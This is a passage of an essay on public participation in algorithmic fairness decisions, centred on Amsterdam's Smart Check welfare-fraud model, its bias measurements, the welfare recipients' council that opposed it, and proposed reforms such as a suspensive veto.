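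These results don't show that the public shares one conception of fairness. The researchers asked about different decisions and offered different options, and participants could choose only from those options. Even if a poll found 60% support for a criterion, someone would still have to decide what to do about the other 40%, who might have the most to lose.

### How the question and the participants change the answer

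Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked three questions about the same variable, such as a defendant's family history. The questions were whether using it was fair, whether using it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether using it would still be fair if it increased the gap between groups. Each question can produce a different list of acceptable variables, so whoever writes the survey partly decides which variables the program may use.

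In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained a fairness rule to people and tested whether they could apply it. Those who understood the rule better tended to like it less. A company could therefore win approval for a criterion by explaining it badly, so whoever runs a survey should check that respondents understand the criterion before counting their answers.

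The choice of participants can change the result too. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues compared a representative sample of Americans with people who work on AI. The AI workers considered values such as fairness and privacy less important and ranked them differently. Women and Black respondents considered them more important than other respondents did. A company would probably get a different answer from its own engineers than from the public.

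### Programs that vote, and panels that talk

A program can also use people's votes directly. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to charities. Somebody has to decide which charity gets each donation, and a nearby charity may need the food less than a distant one.

The researchers worked with staff, volunteers, food donors and charities. Each participant compared pairs of charities that differed in distance, poverty and other factors, and a program used the answers to estimate how much that person cared about each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose the model that represented them better. For every donation, each model ranks the charities and gives them points according to rank. With three charities, first place might earn two points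 and second place one. The program adds up the points, giving some stakeholder groups more weight than others, and recommends the charities with the highest totals.

Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers report that the method improved how the food was distributed. But this was an easier case than decisions about jail or welfare, because few people lose much when a donation goes to a different charity. Somebody also has to decide how much each group's vote counts, and participants gave the most weight to the organisation's own staff. Wong's objection applies here too, because nobody has to give reasons if the models vote on every donation.

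In panels and workshops, participants do have to give reasons for their choices. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), Luo, Nakao and colleagues explained several fairness metrics to 18 people without AI expertise, using credit scoring as the example. Participants first chose a metric individually, then discussed their choices in teams and negotiated a shared one. The study shows that lay people can reach agreement, but results from 18 volunteers don't show what a bank's customers would agree on.

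The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes a practical trade-off between surveys and panels. A survey reaches many people cheaply but often gives them little influence. Panel members can come to understand a technology in depth, but a panel requires a lot of their time and has room for only a few people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed closer investigation, a choice caseworkers normally make. Investigators can then demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the English text of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the project developed.

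Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing debt was the main aim, because people who receive too much in benefits have to repay the excess.

The model used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, even though the city admitted that employees could interpret the label "investigation-worthy" differently. More than half of these cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

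The City of Amsterdam, in *The Fairness Handbook*, advises developers to list the groups a system could harm and the kinds of harm, then follow a decision tree to a fairness definition. For Smart Check, the city chose the false positive share, which is the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

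| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city rejected the last measure, which it thought gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to its effects on vulnerable groups.

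The city's measure also has a weakness. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others needed investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of everyone in each group, the city would count it as fair, but among applicants who did not need investigating, 35% of the non-Dutch and only 26% of the Dutch would be flagged. The gap nearly disappears when few people in either group need investigating. If 5% of Dutch applicants and 10% of the others did, the rates would be 14.7% and 15.6%. So the measure was defensible for live applications but could hide a large gap in data like these.

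### The council of welfare recipients says no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council's 15 members included people on benefits and their advocates, and the city first presented the plan to them in autumn 2021.

Their comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But after two more meetings they still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, told the reporters that everyone on the council was against it.

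Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, and an honest mistake can also leave someone in debt. That is the city's best answer to the 3% figure, but someone who makes an honest mistake needs help with a form rather than a visit from an investigator.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. They had reason to, because a few years earlier the national government had used an algorithm to help spot fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children.

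### Reweighting the data and testing the model live

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applicants it flagged, but those applicants faced no consequences. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

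The developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have the label "investigation-worthy". Giving each of those 60 a weight of 5/6 and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants a weight of 1.25 balances the labels at 50 and 50. Reversing the weights balances the labels for the Western applicants too. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, and variables that stand in for nationality become less useful to the model.

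On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The city's own tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially, as had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The developers had corrected only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

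In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's errors. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to too low a threshold. A model trained on data in which half the cases need investigating will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might be no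 real gap. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, the interval would run from 2 to 11 points.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The team couldn't rule out that the model discriminated, and he later said he would have found a biased pilot very hard to justify. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

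### What each side's standard required

Stopping was reasonable by the city's own standard. The city had promised equal burdens but couldn't show that the model produced them, and the model no longer had an advantage in accuracy to offset this failure.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers who had biases of their own. If the standard is to choose the less biased process, the city needed to compare the model and the caseworkers on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that this was impossible because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Either way, the comparison only makes sense if the city also corrects its caseworkers' biases. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare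 process but had postponed it several times when the investigation was published.

The Participation Council's standard ruled out any use of the model by the city. Equal error rates would not have resolved an objection about proportionality, and no fairness metric could have expressed it. De Zwart objected to judging people's future behaviour from past data, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

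The pilot confirmed the council's fear that the model would discriminate, but it didn't settle the argument about proportionality, which would apply even to an unbiased model. Van der Vliet was consistent, since she said the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too.

Surveys and workshops that ask people to choose between metrics rule out the council's answer. In the experiment by Harrison and colleagues, even when most participants considered a program fair, they didn't agree that it was preferable to a human judge. Any consultation on a criterion should therefore include the option of not using a program. Tilburg University's *Handreiking voor niet discriminerende algoritmes*, a Dutch handbook on preventing discrimination, advises organisations to involve affected groups from the beginning and to check first whether they can reach their goal without an algorithm.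 Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud may be better than detecting it.

### Consultation without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein classed consultation, in the middle of the ladder, as tokenism because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. The Participation Council had somewhat more influence than that, since the city accepted its advice on how to build the model, including changes to the list of variables. But the city rejected its advice on whether to build the model at all.

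The city's guidelines now present Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and describe the council's input as "valuable". They mention that the project ended but not that the council had asked the city to end it.

In January 2024 the city council, Amsterdam's elected assembly, abolished the Participation Council. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later the assembly created a successor, governed by the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new council may advise the city's executive with or without a request. When the executive requests advice, the council has six weeks to respond, which it can extend once by up to four weeks. The executive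 must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time but may ignore late advice. The executive also appoints the council's members and chair.

The City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on the advisory council for people who use the services it advises on or representatives of their organisations. Former members of the Participation Council can't join. The explanatory notes present this as a way to give other people a turn, but it also excludes the people who know most about what happened with Smart Check.

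### What would give participation force

Publishing the criterion and the results is the easiest reform, and Amsterdam published more than most. It gave the reporters its model and code, ran their tests on data it couldn't legally share, and sent back totals for each group. Without that, outsiders could not have checked the reversal in the pilot.

But the public register is less informative. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check, lists the algorithm as out of use and was last changed in September 2025. It still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at choosing applications. A duty to publish should cover results from live use as well as earlier expectations.

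A right to contest would let people act on what they read. Ordinary appeals don't do this, because someone who is investigated and then cleared has no adverse decision to appeal. The new advisory council can't help either, since its rules exclude individual complaints. Organisations of welfare recipients would need the right to demand group-level results and to challenge the criterion itself before a court or regulator. Campaigners in France are already suing the national welfare authority over an algorithm they say discriminates against poor and disabled people, although a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

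A veto works earlier. With one, the Participation Council would have ended Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. But 15 unelected people would have made that decision for about 35,000 welfare recipients and everyone who pays for the system. A veto also favours existing practice, however biased, because blocking a model leaves the caseworkers in place.

A suspensive veto would avoid much of this problem. The council's objection would halt the project until the elected assembly had debated it, voted in public and given its reasons. The assembly could then overrule the welfare recipients. In Amsterdam, assembly members learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city had informed them instead of asking them to vote.
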